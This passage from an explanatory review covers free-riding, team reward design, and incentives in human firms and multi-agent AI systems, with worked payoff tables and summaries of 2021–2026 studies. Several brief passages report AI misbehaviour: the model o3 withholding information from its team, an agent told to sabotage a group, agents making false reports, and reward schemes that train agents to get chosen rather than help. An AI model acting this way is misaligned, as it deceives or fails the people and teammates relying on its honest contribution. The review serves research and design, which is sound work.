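In another part of their study, He and colleagues found that a group and its members can improve together. Four copies of a small model discussed planning puzzles and submitted one plan. A program checked the plans, and the researchers trained the next generation of the model on the ones that worked. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

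| Generation | One agent's final plan | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 61% |
| First | 61% | 86% |
| Second | 71% | 94% |
| Third | 75% | 94% |

The bottom-up assumption predicts this pattern. No agent had a private payoff, so none had a reason to hold back, and one good plan could serve the whole group. The gains shrank as the group approached a perfect score.

This process did include an intervention, however, because a new generation replaced the old one only if its group did better on fresh puzzles. A change that helped the members but hurt the group would not have survived. Pappu and colleagues likewise used the team's results to decide which procedures to keep, and Hwang and colleagues reversed changes to a team when they clearly lowered its score. The simulated users who copied one another's assistants had no such check, because they compared only what each assistant earned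 for its own user.

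## What can the designer of an organisation change?

A manager can influence how hard people work only indirectly, by changing how the company pays them, what it checks, what standard it sets and who works with whom. Each of these choices affects free-riding, and several need resetting when people become more capable.

### Paying people for their own output

In the two-worker example of the company game, where pay above 1 adds no satisfaction, output fell from 2 to 1.8 as ability rose from 1 to 1.2. The weight of a worker's own output in their pay, s, was 0.5.

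Suppose the company raises s to 0.8. At γ = 1.2, scrounging beside a working colleague now yields 0.72 instead of 0.90, while working still yields 0.80. Both workers therefore work again, and total output rises to 2.4. But once γ passes 1.33, scrounging beside a working colleague yields more than 0.80, so each worker again has a reason to scrounge.

| Ability (γ) | Output at s = 0.5 | Output at s = 0.8 | Output at s = 1 |
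|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.20 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1.33 | 1.87 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 1.50 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

A higher s delays the fall in output but makes it steeper. At s = 0.8, output drops from 2.67 to 1.60 while ability rises by only a fifth. Above γ = 1.6, nobody works at any of these values of s, because each worker can get 0.80 without effort even if the colleague also does nothing. A higher s does give workers some protection. At s = 0.8, their payoff never falls as ability rises, so the reversal disappears and the loss falls only on the company.

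If a cap on bonuses causes the plateau, removing the cap is a better remedy. With s = 0.5 and workers who value every dollar equally, both workers will work without the cap whenever γ is above 0.8, but the company's bonus bill rises in step with output.

### Dividing what the team produces

A company can pay people for their own output only if it can tell who produced what. Often it can see only the team's result. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström proved, in Malenfant's summary, that when effort is hidden and team members divide exactly what they produce, no sharing rule generally leads them to make the efficient effort.

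In a two-member version of the earlier equal-sharing team, each member has ability 1, and effort e costs a member e²/2. At the efficient effort of 1 each, output is 2, and 1 is left after subtracting the members' costs. With equal shares, each member chooses an effort of 0.5, so output is 1 and only 0.75 is left. Giving one member 70% of the output and the other 30% changes their efforts to 0.7 and 0.3, which leaves 0.71.

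A more complicated rule for dividing the output doesn't solve the problem. For both members to work efficiently, each would have to lose a full unit of pay whenever output fell by one unit. Their total pay would then have to fall by two units, but under any rule that divides all the output between them, it falls by only one.

The members here make half the efficient effort, and a team's loss depends on its size and the cost of effort. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Yu and Pant, 2026) therefore overstates Holmström's result by describing it as universal shirking.

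An outside party, such as an owner, can break the link between what the team produces and what its members receive. For example, the owner can pay each of two members 1 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who slacks even slightly loses the whole payment, so working is worthwhile as long as the other member works. But if one member does nothing, the other would bear an effort cost of 2 to reach the target alone and earn only 1, so it is also an equilibrium for neither to work.

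Alternatively, the owner can pay each member the team's entire output minus a fixed fee of 1. Each member then earns one more unit for every unit they add, whatever the other does. Both make an effort of 1, and the owner pays them 2 in total, which equals the team's output.

Training has very different effects under the two schemes. Suppose it makes each unit of effort add 2 units of output instead of 1. With the target, the members can halve their effort and still collect the bonus, so output stays at 2. With the fee, they double their effort and output rises to 8, but the owner then owes them 14 in total and has to raise the fee to 4 to break even.

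Both schemes also let the owner profit when the team falls short. If output is 1.8, the owner keeps all of it under the target scheme and 0.2 under the fee scheme. Members may reasonably worry that the owner will obstruct them or secretly pay one of them to slack.

### Checks and peer pressure

Holmström's theorem no longer applies if somebody can observe effort. In the two-worker example with s = 0.5 and γ = 1.2, scrounging beside a working colleague yields 0.10 more than working. If the company catches a quarter of those who scrounge, it can remove this temptation by fining each one it catches slightly more than 0.40.

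The same fine stops deterring scroungers as ability rises. At γ = 2, someone who scrounges beside a working colleague earns 1.50. A fine of 0.40 leaves them with 1.10, and pay above 1 makes no difference to them. If people ease off because they already earn enough, the company may need a penalty other than money.

Colleagues often see what managers can't. Yu and Pant write that Kandel and Lazear (1992) showed that peer pressure and mutual monitoring can overcome shirking, but only if members care about one another's welfare. In the pair that divides its output equally, if each member values the other's payoff half as much as their own, an extra unit of output is worth 0.75 to each instead of 0.50. Each member's effort then rises to 0.75, and the pair's total output minus costs rises from 0.75 to 0.94.

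However, team members can also free-ride on peer pressure. Someone who confronts a slacker bears the unpleasantness alone, while the whole team benefits. In a large team, everyone may leave the confrontation to somebody else.

Yu and Pant build a model in which loyal members enjoy the team's success and find work less of a burden. Across 3,125 combinations of settings, the median effort of very loyal members was 15 times that of the least loyal. This mostly reflects what the model assumes about loyalty, and doesn't show that a company can create loyalty or how much it would gain from doing so. They also compare the model with the history of Apache, a volunteer project that makes web server software, where the top 15 contributors made over 80% of the changes to the code. Differences in loyalty would explain this pattern, but so would differences in skill or free time.

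### Raising the pass mark

*Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira, 2024) simulates pairs of agents that decide how much of their time to spend on a joint task. A member with a skill of 1 who works all the time produces 10 units. The pair receives a single grade, which rises most steeply around the pass mark and then levels off. Each member's payoff is this grade multiplied by the square of their free time. The agents learn by trial and error over 50,000 rounds.

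The table shows a pair with skills of 0.3 and 0.9 on a task where their contributions add up. Their skills and the time they spent determine the output.

| Pass mark | Weaker member's time | Stronger member's time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 41% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0% | 61% | 5.5 |
| 7 | 20% | 73% | 7.2 |

At the two lower pass marks, the stronger member working alone takes the pair comfortably past the mark. The grade has begun to level off there, so the weaker member has little reason to help. At a pass mark of 7, the stronger member alone would only just reach it. The grade is still rising steeply at that point, so the weaker member starts to work.

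Pass marks also determine who benefits from training. With a mark of 5, two members who each have a skill of 0.5 spend 52% of their time on the task and produce 5.2 units. Raising both skills to 0.9 increases output by only 11%, to 5.8, because the members cut their time on the task to 32%. If the mark also rises to 7, output reaches 7.7. If a company trains its staff but expects no more of them, they may take most of the benefit as free time.

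A higher standard can also be useless or harmful. Two members with skills of 0.3 failed at a standard of 5, and raising it to 7 barely changed how much they worked. On tasks where the better contribution counts most, some less skilled pairs produced less when the standard rose from 5 to 7. In a pair with skills of 0.5 and 0.7, the weaker member contributed in one equilibrium at a standard of 3 but always free-rode at higher standards. On tasks where the worse contribution counts most, a higher standard never reduced anyone's effort.

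These results depend on how much the agents value free time. People who care more about the grade would respond differently.

### Choosing who works together

Under equal sharing, a team member can be worse off for being more able. In the simulated pair with skills of 0.3 and 0.9 and a pass mark of 5, suppose training raises the weaker member's skill to 0.5. That member, who previously did nothing, now spends 16% of their time on the task. By the model's formulas, the trained member's payoff falls by about a quarter, while the stronger member's rises by about half.

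A simple calculation shows when the more able members fare worse than their colleagues. Suppose n members share the total output equally, and a member who produces x bears a burden of θk(x), where a more able member has a lower θ. Everyone produces until one more unit would add 1/n to their burden. Each member's total burden is then

k(x)/(n × k′(x))

where k′(x) is the rate at which k rises. If k(x) is x², this equals x/(2n), so the more able members, who produce more, also bear more of a burden for the same pay. They fare better than their colleagues only if the burden rises so steeply that ability mainly makes the work easier instead of leading them to do much more of it. In mathematical terms, ability is a disadvantage where the logarithm of k is concave and an advantage where it is convex.

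The designer can change this by giving the more able member a larger share. The table compares a mixed pair with a pair of identical members that has the same potential, again for the team in which effort e costs e²/2.

| Members' abilities | Shares | Output | Output minus burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 50% each | 2.5 | 1.88 |
| 2 and 1 | 80% and 20% | 3.4 | 2.10 |
| 1.58 each | 50% each | 2.5 | 1.88 |
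| Either pair, efficient effort | – | 5.0 | 2.50 |

With equal shares, the mixed pair produces too little but divides the work efficiently: shifting some of the same work from one member to the other would not raise their combined payoff. The more able member gets a payoff of 0.75 and the other gets 1.13. If the more able member's share rises to 80%, the payoffs become 1.44 and 0.66. The work is then divided less efficiently, but the pair produces enough extra output to raise its combined payoff.

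For the identical pair, no sharing rule does better than equal shares. This fits Yildirim's (2023) point that free-riding is often worst among identical contributors. A mixed team gives the designer someone to concentrate the reward on.

Mixing abilities can help or hurt a team, depending on how its members' contributions combine. López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues compared a pair with skills of 0.5 each to a pair with skills of 0.3 and 0.7. The equally skilled pair produced more when the worse contribution counted most (2.65 against 1.63), and the mixed pair produced more when the better contribution counted most (5.00 against 3.89). When contributions were added together, the two pairs produced almost the same amount.

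### Letting people choose their tasks

Bayer and other companies now let teams choose much of their own work. *On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design* (Leitner, 2021) simulates an organisation whose five departments make 15 yes-or-no decisions between them. How well each decision works out depends on some of the others, which may be another department's. In most periods, each department considers changing one of its decisions and changes it if it expects its own pay to rise.

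Every 25 periods, the departments can auction decisions to one another. Short-sighted departments bid for decisions that are currently doing well, while long-sighted ones try to collect decisions that affect each other. Leitner compared organisations with each kind of department to one whose designer had grouped related decisions in advance.

| Pay based on own results | Pay based on others' results | Departments that choose their own tasks, compared with the fixed design |
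|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Worse, especially if short-sighted and facing closely connected decisions |
| 50% | 50% | About equal in the end |
| 25% | 75% | Better if short-sighted, equal if long-sighted |

Leitner (2023), in *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation*, found a similar pattern across eight arrangements of the decisions and a wider range of pay schemes. Short-sighted departments did best when pay depended mostly on others' results and worst when it depended mostly on their own.

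The 25/75 scheme, which Leitner calls altruistic, is close to paying everyone for the organisation's overall result. A department with three of the 15 decisions accounts for 20% of that result, and the scheme gives its own results a weight of 25%. Suppose a change raises the average value of the department's own decisions by 0.10 and lowers the average of the other twelve by 0.05. The overall average falls by 0.02. A department paid entirely or half for its own results would still make the change, but one on the 25/75 scheme would not.

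It is less clear why short-sighted bidding beats a careful design. Leitner compares the constant exchange of tasks to job rotation, in which people discover what they do best. But in the model a decision is worth the same whichever department makes it, so the gain can't come from matching tasks to skills. Perhaps new groupings of tasks help departments find improvements they would otherwise miss.

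Working together can also help. In Leitner (2022), *Collaborative search and autonomous task allocation in organizations of learning agents*, neighbouring departments sometimes chose changes jointly. With the 25/75 scheme, the self-organised departments beat the fixed design when the decisions fell into separate groups, but only matched it when the decisions were more closely connected.

Agents give up nothing by making an effort in any of these simulations, so the simulations test coordination and not free-riding. The pay that coordinates agents best could sharply reduce their effort. In the two-worker example at γ = 1.2, neither worker makes the effort if s is lowered to 0.25, and output falls to 1.2. A designer therefore has to know whether people are poorly coordinated or not working hard enough, because the two problems require opposite changes to pay.

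### Giving everyone better AI tools

Giving all workers a better AI tool raises what each of them can do, but the company's output may not rise with it, sometimes because the company hasn't reorganised the work. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) models a job as a series of steps, in which a person has to check the AI system's work at the end of each unbroken run of steps it performs. If the system can do the second and fourth steps, a person does the third and makes two checks. Once it can do the third as well, one check is enough. Even with nobody free-riding, small improvements may therefore achieve little until they connect separate runs and the company regroups the tasks.

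*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) studies a single worker. If the tool always works and the worker's skill is fixed, a better tool reduces effort but never output. Output can fall if the tool is unreliable and the worker has to decide how hard to work before knowing whether the tool has succeeded.

Suppose a finished job is worth 1 to the worker, doing it personally lowers the worker's payoff by 0.2, and a tool does the whole job when it works. If the tool works 75% of the time, the worker's effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. That is worth more than 0.2, so the worker does the job and it always succeeds. If the tool improves to 85%, effort adds only 15 points, so the worker relies on the tool and success falls from 100% to 85%. The worker is better off, with a payoff of 0.85 instead of 0.80, but an employer who cares more about failures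 may not be. If the worker could see whether the tool had failed before deciding whether to do the job, the job would always succeed.

In the model, a better tool can also lower long-run output, but only if people's skills fade quickly enough and depend strongly enough on effort. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned to use a new code library. Those with AI help were not significantly more productive, and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding and debugging. Developers who asked the AI system conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions themselves kept more of the skill. Aouad and colleagues suggest remedies that include training and making the tool slightly less convenient so that people stay involved.

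One person's response to a tool can also hurt colleagues. *Collaborating with GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two workers, here called Cara and Dan, who each receive 30% of their joint output, while their manager keeps the rest. Output depends on their contributions multiplied together, so each needs the other. A free AI tool helps only with Dan's part of the work.

Without the tool, Cara works at full effort and Dan at a quarter of it. With the tool, Dan's effort falls to zero. The rest of the table follows from the model's formulas.

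| | Total output | Cara's payoff | Dan's payoff | Manager's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 4.00 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 1.60 |
| Tool, same shares | 3.58 | 0.38 | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| Tool, Dan's share raised to 42% | 8.76 | 1.94 | 1.60 | 2.45 |
| Tool replaces Dan | 3.58 | 0.38 | 0 | 2.50 |

The tool doubles Dan's payoff but leaves Cara and the manager worse off. Raising Dan's share to 42% would make full effort worthwhile for him and more than double output. Most of that gain comes from the larger share, which would raise output to 8 even without the tool. But the manager earns slightly more by replacing Dan with the tool, even though the team then produces less than half as much. So the best choice for the manager's budget may be far from the best choice for output.

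*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), which also models the choice of whom to replace, assumes that AI always makes the effort. Managers can't be sure of that, because the reasoning model o3 withheld information from its team even when sending it carried no penalty.

Checking the AI system's output creates another problem for groups, which *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if everyone checked, but each person gains by accepting the output and leaving the checking to others. Hila assumes these payoffs rather than measuring them, but a small example shows how a better AI system could create them.

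Suppose two colleagues each use AI to write a report. An uncaught error costs 10, which they share equally. Checking a report costs its author 1 and catches any error.

| Reports with an error | Value of checking to the author | Do they check? | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.00 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.25 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.75 | No | 1.50 |
| 10% | 0.50 | No | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.25 | No | 0.50 |

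Once the error rate falls below 20%, checking is no longer worthwhile for the author, who bears only half the harm from an error. Both people stop checking, and they are worse off than when the tool was less accurate unless the error rate drops below 10%. In a group of ten who shared the harm from errors equally, nobody would check even at a 40% error rate, so a better tool could only help.

Hila proposes that institutions set rules about checking and enforce them with audits and penalties. In the example with two colleagues, such a rule is worthwhile only while the error rate is above 10%. Human involvement can also make the result worse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than people and AI together.

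## What can the designer of a multi-agent AI system change?

The designer of an AI team usually has more control than a manager of people. During training, an agent's reward is a number the designer chooses. The designer can also decide what each agent sees and which agents give instructions. But AI teams also fail for reasons other than free-riding, and a new reward won't help agents that never receive the information they need.

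### Better models or better rules

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (August 2026) compares two ways to repair a failing team: using a better model, and changing the rules for how agents share and check information. In one puzzle, 16 clue cards together show which of 12 answers is right, but no agent sees enough cards to solve it alone. Agents running a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, copied their clues into a shared table. The system checked each entry against the original card, and a final agent gave the answer.

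A stronger model can't use a clue that never reaches it. When an average of 36% of the decisive clues reached the shared table, the team was right 26% of the time. It was right 96% of the time when 76% of the clues reached the table, and always right when all of them did. The small model with the shared table beat a model almost nine times as large by 58 percentage points, when the larger model made the same number of calls without the table.

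But a good enough model may not need the rules. In three other tasks, such as tracking which record was the latest, the rules helped DeepSeek V3.2 a lot and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat. They did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could already do the work from the raw records.

Sometimes the problem is the format in which an agent receives the evidence. In another test, agents' accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher when they read the selected passages in order than when they read the same passages in a more elaborate shared format.

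A better model is the natural remedy when agents have the right information but reason badly about it. But if agents are missing clues or have received false reports, a better model may make the same mistakes.

### Teams that outvote their experts

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tests. For the fourth column, the researchers told the team which member was strongest on each problem. The last column shows what a team would score if it always followed that member.

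| Test | Best model alone | Team | Team told whom to trust | Always following the strongest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

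Pappu and colleagues report that teams lose up to 41.1% compared with their expert, based on a team score of 28 and an expert score of 47.5 on the very hard questions. The "expert" is a different model from one problem to the next, and nobody had told the team which model it was. Compared with the best single model, the team was at most 2 points behind on four tests and 10.5 behind on the fifth. Once the team knew which model was the expert, it beat the best single model on four of the five tests. Each test had only 100 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

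Stronger evidence comes from a task in which teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a fire on a yacht. The researchers gave one agent the coastguard's reasoning about every item. The team's ranking had 56% more error than that agent's own, and 59% more when the other agents knew who the expert was. The others often suggested a compromise between the expert's view and their own. In two of the three such tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. These teams used two small older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may defer to experts more readily.

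Upgrading one member of such a team may achieve little, because the others can outvote it. A designer could give the strongest member the final say, but that would remove some protection against sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the team, the agents' tendency to compromise seemed to limit the damage.

### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) compared a single coordinator that served all users with teams in which each agent served a different user. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the team achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

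As the team grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. An idle agent gained nothing from the others' work, since its own user's jobs didn't run, so this was not free-riding. The agents seem to have lacked someone to decide which jobs mattered most. With a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

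Having a lead made little difference in another task, in which users placed a group order or booked a trip together and one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Agents often completed the order before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran the cases in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request. The teams respected it 46% of the time when nothing was changed and 47% when only a lead could complete the order. They respected it 73% of the time when no agent could complete the order until it had read its messages.

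In a third task, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions about when and how to book raised their success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. The researchers tested these instructions only on the teams, so a coordinator with equally good instructions might still do better.

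### A reward that matches the group's result

When agents do respond to a bad incentive, the designer can change their goals. This works only if the agents learn from their rewards or are instructed to pursue a particular score.

Wolpert and Tumer call a system "factored" if a change in behaviour by one agent alone raises that agent's private reward exactly when it raises the group's result. No agent can then gain by making the group do worse. Private rewards that add up to the group's result don't guarantee this. In the foraging game, the animals' payoffs add up to all the food they find, but one animal can eat more by scrounging while the group eats less.

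The difference reward meets the condition. Let G be the group's score and G₋ᵢ the score with agent i's contribution taken out. Agent i's reward is

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

The second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in the agent's behaviour changes Dᵢ by exactly as much as it changes G. Wolpert and Tumer called their version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

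Suppose the three foragers are robots, and the designer wants them to collect as much as possible. Ability γ is 1 and the finder's share is 1/4. Together, the robots collect 3 units, plus 1 more for each producer. The table gives one robot's reward under three schemes, first for producing and then for scrounging.

| The other two robots | Original sharing rule | Common team reward | Difference reward |
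|---|---|---|---|
| Both produce | 2.00 / 2.50 | 6 / 5 | 2 / 1 |
| One produces | 1.25 / 1.50 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 1 |
| Neither produces | 1.00 / 1.00 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 1 |

Under the sharing rule, all three scrounge and collect 3 units. With the difference reward, producing is always worth 1 more than scrounging, so all three produce and collect 6. This holds at every level of ability, so raising ability can no longer cause a reversal. A designer can use this reward because a robot can learn from any number it is given, whereas real animals live on what they eat.

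### Why a common reward is hard to learn from

The common team reward, which gives every agent G itself, also meets Wolpert and Tumer's condition. In the table, a robot always gets 1 more for producing than for scrounging, as with the difference reward. But a robot that scrounges while both others produce gets 5, and one that produces while both others scrounge gets only 4, so each robot has to work out how much of its reward came from its own action.

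Learning from the common reward gets harder as the team grows. Suppose every robot produces half the time at random. With the common reward, a robot needs about 36 rounds in a team of 10, and about 400 in a team of 100, before the benefit of producing is twice the standard error of its estimate. With the difference reward, it learns the benefit after trying each option once.

The difference reward doesn't solve every learning problem. It wouldn't help the lazy agent whose clumsy attempts lower the team's score, because those attempts would lower its difference reward too. It also doesn't rule out bad equilibria. If lifting a box takes two robots and trying uses energy, a robot that tries alone lowers the group's score, so both may stay idle even though they would do better by trying together.

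### Estimating the result without an agent

To use a difference reward, the designer needs the group's score and an estimate of what that score would have been without the agent. In a simple game this takes one subtraction, but the estimate can be harder to make in a real system, where the agent may have influenced much of what the others did.

A rough estimate of an agent's effect on the group can be good enough. Wolpert and Tumer simulated computer networks in which each router learned where to send data. To estimate the network's cost without one router's decision, they removed all traffic heading for the same destination, which they acknowledged was a poor approximation. Networks in which each router instead took the lowest-cost path for its own traffic still had costs per packet up to 32% higher. The learning routers also almost always avoided Braess's paradox.

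*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to pairs of language models. A "thinker" wrote reasoning that a "solver" used to answer a maths problem. The thinker's reward was based on the pair's result minus the result the solver got alone, so the thinker earned no credit for helping with a problem the solver could already do.

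In the main experiment, this raised scores on 500 maths problems by 1.0 to 2.2 points compared with a common reward, across four models. Other results were mixed. On a set of competition problems, three of the models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. The method also used more computing than the common reward, because the solver had to answer a second time on its own.

The same subtraction wouldn't work for the solver, because without the solver there would be no answer to score. The designer can instead compare what an agent did with what it does on average. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains that subtracting any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own action preserves the condition.

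*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that rewarding whichever agent's answer the system uses generally trains agents to get chosen rather than to help the system. In the paper's example, two agents each propose an answer, and the system uses the first agent's answer 80% of the time. A correct answer is worth 1.

| Correct answers | First agent's reward if paid only when chosen | First agent's difference reward |
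|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the first agent's | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only the second agent's | 0 | −0.8 |

When both answers are correct, the first agent adds nothing but still earns 0.8 by being chosen instead of the second. When only the second agent is correct, the first does harm by being chosen, but only the difference reward penalises it.

Ben-Gal and Tong also prove that difference-type rewards can improve on a common reward only by reducing noise, because both push each agent in the same direction on average. In their training runs, teams of nine agents learned faster with a difference-type reward than with a common one, but teams of three showed no clear difference. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a common reward becomes less informative as the team grows.

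The amount of computation required may limit the method in long projects. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, estimating what would have happened without each message takes more computation as the agents' record gets longer and they send more messages.

### Rewarding the weakest member

Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2025), in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member*, tried a reward that needs no such estimate. Four simulated agents collected food in a room and could hand it to one another. All four then received the same score, which was the average, highest or lowest amount that the individual agents had collected.

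The agents evolved over 50,000 generations. In groups of identical agents, rewarding the weakest member's result produced about as much food in total as rewarding the average, with no statistically significant difference. But when the weakest member's result was rewarded, the agents shared the food almost equally. The pattern was similar when a single program learned to control all four agents.

Schossau and colleagues conclude that their method also does better than purely selfish strategies. The experiment doesn't show this, because none of the three rewards was based only on an agent's own food.

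Suppose four agents collect 8, 6, 5 and 3 units, so each gets a reward equal to the lowest amount, 3. If the strongest gives up 4 units to help the weakest collect 1 more, everyone's reward rises to 4, but the total falls from 22 to 19. The weakest-member reward therefore meets Wolpert and Tumer's condition only if the designer's goal is to help the agent that does worst. That goal could make sense when each agent serves a different person, or when a system is only as reliable as its weakest part.

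### What agents see of one another

A designer who can't change the rewards may still be able to change what agents know about each other. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, November 2026), groups of ten agents played six games for 20 rounds. Every agent received a summary of the group's last result. The researchers also varied the number of links between agents, from none to all 90 possible. Each link let one agent see what one other agent had done. The table gives the group's score, where higher is better.

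| Game | Agents see no one else's actions | Agents see everyone's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a common pool | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Contribute to a project that pays only after reaching a target | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| Go to a bar that is enjoyable only when uncrowded | 192 | 125 |
| Try an unknown option that may be better for everyone | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Choose numbers that add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 |
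| Hunt together for a large prize or alone for a small one | 2,082 | 2,408 |

In the common-pool game, each token an agent contributed earned the group 5 tokens but returned only half a token to the agent. By the game's payoff formula, the fall in the score means that average contributions fell from about 13 tokens out of 20 to about 6. Agents tended to move towards what they saw others doing, and in this game low contributions spread. In the game with an unknown option, one agent's discovery could help every agent that saw it.

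Scores rose in the hunting game, but the trend wasn't significant. The other five trends were significant, though scores didn't change steadily with each added link.

The pattern of links mattered too. With 40 links, two close-knit clusters with few connections between them did worst in all three games where visibility was harmful, scoring 13 to 33% below the best arrangement.

Ilami and Heydari used only one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and their agents could respond to free-riders only by changing their own behaviour. Other agents may have better responses, such as the punishment that kept contributions high in *Avalon-M1*. Agents have to identify free-riders to punish them, so hiding everyone's behaviour could also prevent punishment.

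### Who reports to whom

*Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) tested the effect of team structure in 25 simulated wildfire missions. Up to 50 agents controlled firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters. Its system, ORCH, places the agents under two kinds of manager. One divides up work that agents can do at the same time, such as searching different areas. The other puts work in order, so that drones find the fire before helicopters carry crews to it.

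| System | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| ORCH, structure designed by a human expert | 53.1% |
| ORCH, structure designed by a language model with a second model as critic | 42.2% |
| ORCH, structure designed by a language model without a critic | 35.2% |
| Four earlier systems | 6.9–13.5% |

The human-designed version also scored 64% higher on average than the four earlier systems. But ORCH differs from them in more than structure. For example, its agents can object to an assignment they can't carry out, and the manager then revises the plan. Comparing the three versions of ORCH gives better evidence about structure, since they share the same procedures. Without a critic, language models tended to add managers and layers that the mission didn't need.

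Ji and colleagues ran every system with eight different models. The choice of model made a significant difference, but larger models weren't always better. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 did better within ORCH than the larger ChatGPT-5.4. The benefit of ORCH's structure did not differ significantly between models, so a better model was no substitute for it. The agents all had the same goal, so the results concern coordination, not free-riding.

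### One owner or many

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) points out that a designer who builds every agent in a system can choose the agents' goals, whereas a regulator has to work around the goals people already have. The designer therefore doesn't need auctions or other schemes to make agents reveal information honestly.

Owners of today's AI teams often have less control than this, because they use a model that another company trained. They can write its instructions but can't remove all its habits. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, responded in opposite ways to the same payoffs in Malenfant's scripted test.

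In an open system, agents work for different people, and nobody can set all their goals. Whoever runs the shared platform can still set rules, control access and decide payments. For example, a rule can block agents from completing an order before they read their messages. Paliskara and colleagues warn that such a system may not have a lead agent, since nobody may have the authority to appoint one.

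Payments can partly substitute for a difference reward by charging agents for the harm they cause others. In the earlier example of Braess's paradox with 4,000 drivers, a toll on each narrow road worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time would cut the average journey from 80 minutes to just under 65. Payments can also encourage agents to help each other, as the small bonus for sending information did for some models.

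A penalty works only if someone can detect the offence. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* simulates a group in which some agents can gain by making false reports. Checking 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%, while using more capable agents without checks raised it to only 40%. When the checks couldn't distinguish false reports from true ones, penalties of any size had no effect. Llama and Mistral models, however, reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the study doesn't show whether checks would deter a dishonest language model.

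### Testing an upgrade

Before giving every agent a better model, a designer could measure the direct effect of the upgrade separately from the agents' response to it. The following test is inferred from the models and experiments described so far and is not an established method.

1. Measure the group's result with the old agents.
2. Upgrade the agents but make them keep the same division of work and the same level of effort. Measure again.
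3. Let the agents choose freely until the results stop changing, and measure a third time.
4. Remove the agents one at a time to see what each contributes.

The table applies the first three steps to two earlier examples. In the foraging game with three animals and a finder's share of 1/4, ability rises from 1/3 to 0.6. In the task where either agent's success is enough, one agent's chance of success with effort rises from 80% to 90%.

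| | Foraging game: total food | Either-or task: chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | 4.0 | 96% |
| After the upgrade, same behaviour | 4.8 | 98% |
| After the agents adapt | 3.3 | 93% |

A designer who stopped at the second measurement would approve both upgrades. If the result doesn't rise even at the second measurement, the agents' response isn't the cause, and the designer should look for a bottleneck or lost information. If it rises and then falls, the agents may be free-riding or getting in one another's way. Removing an agent while keeping the others' behaviour unchanged can help to show which. The group does slightly worse or no differently without a free-rider, but better without an agent that was obstructing the rest.

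In the either-or task, removing the second agent before the upgrade would lower the chance of success by 16 percentage points. After the upgrade, removing it would lower the chance by 8 points if both agents still worked, and by 3 points once the second agent had stopped working. So more than half of the fall in the second agent's contribution comes from having a better partner, and the rest comes from its reduced effort. A designer who measured only the 16-point and 3-point effects might blame the agent for the whole fall.

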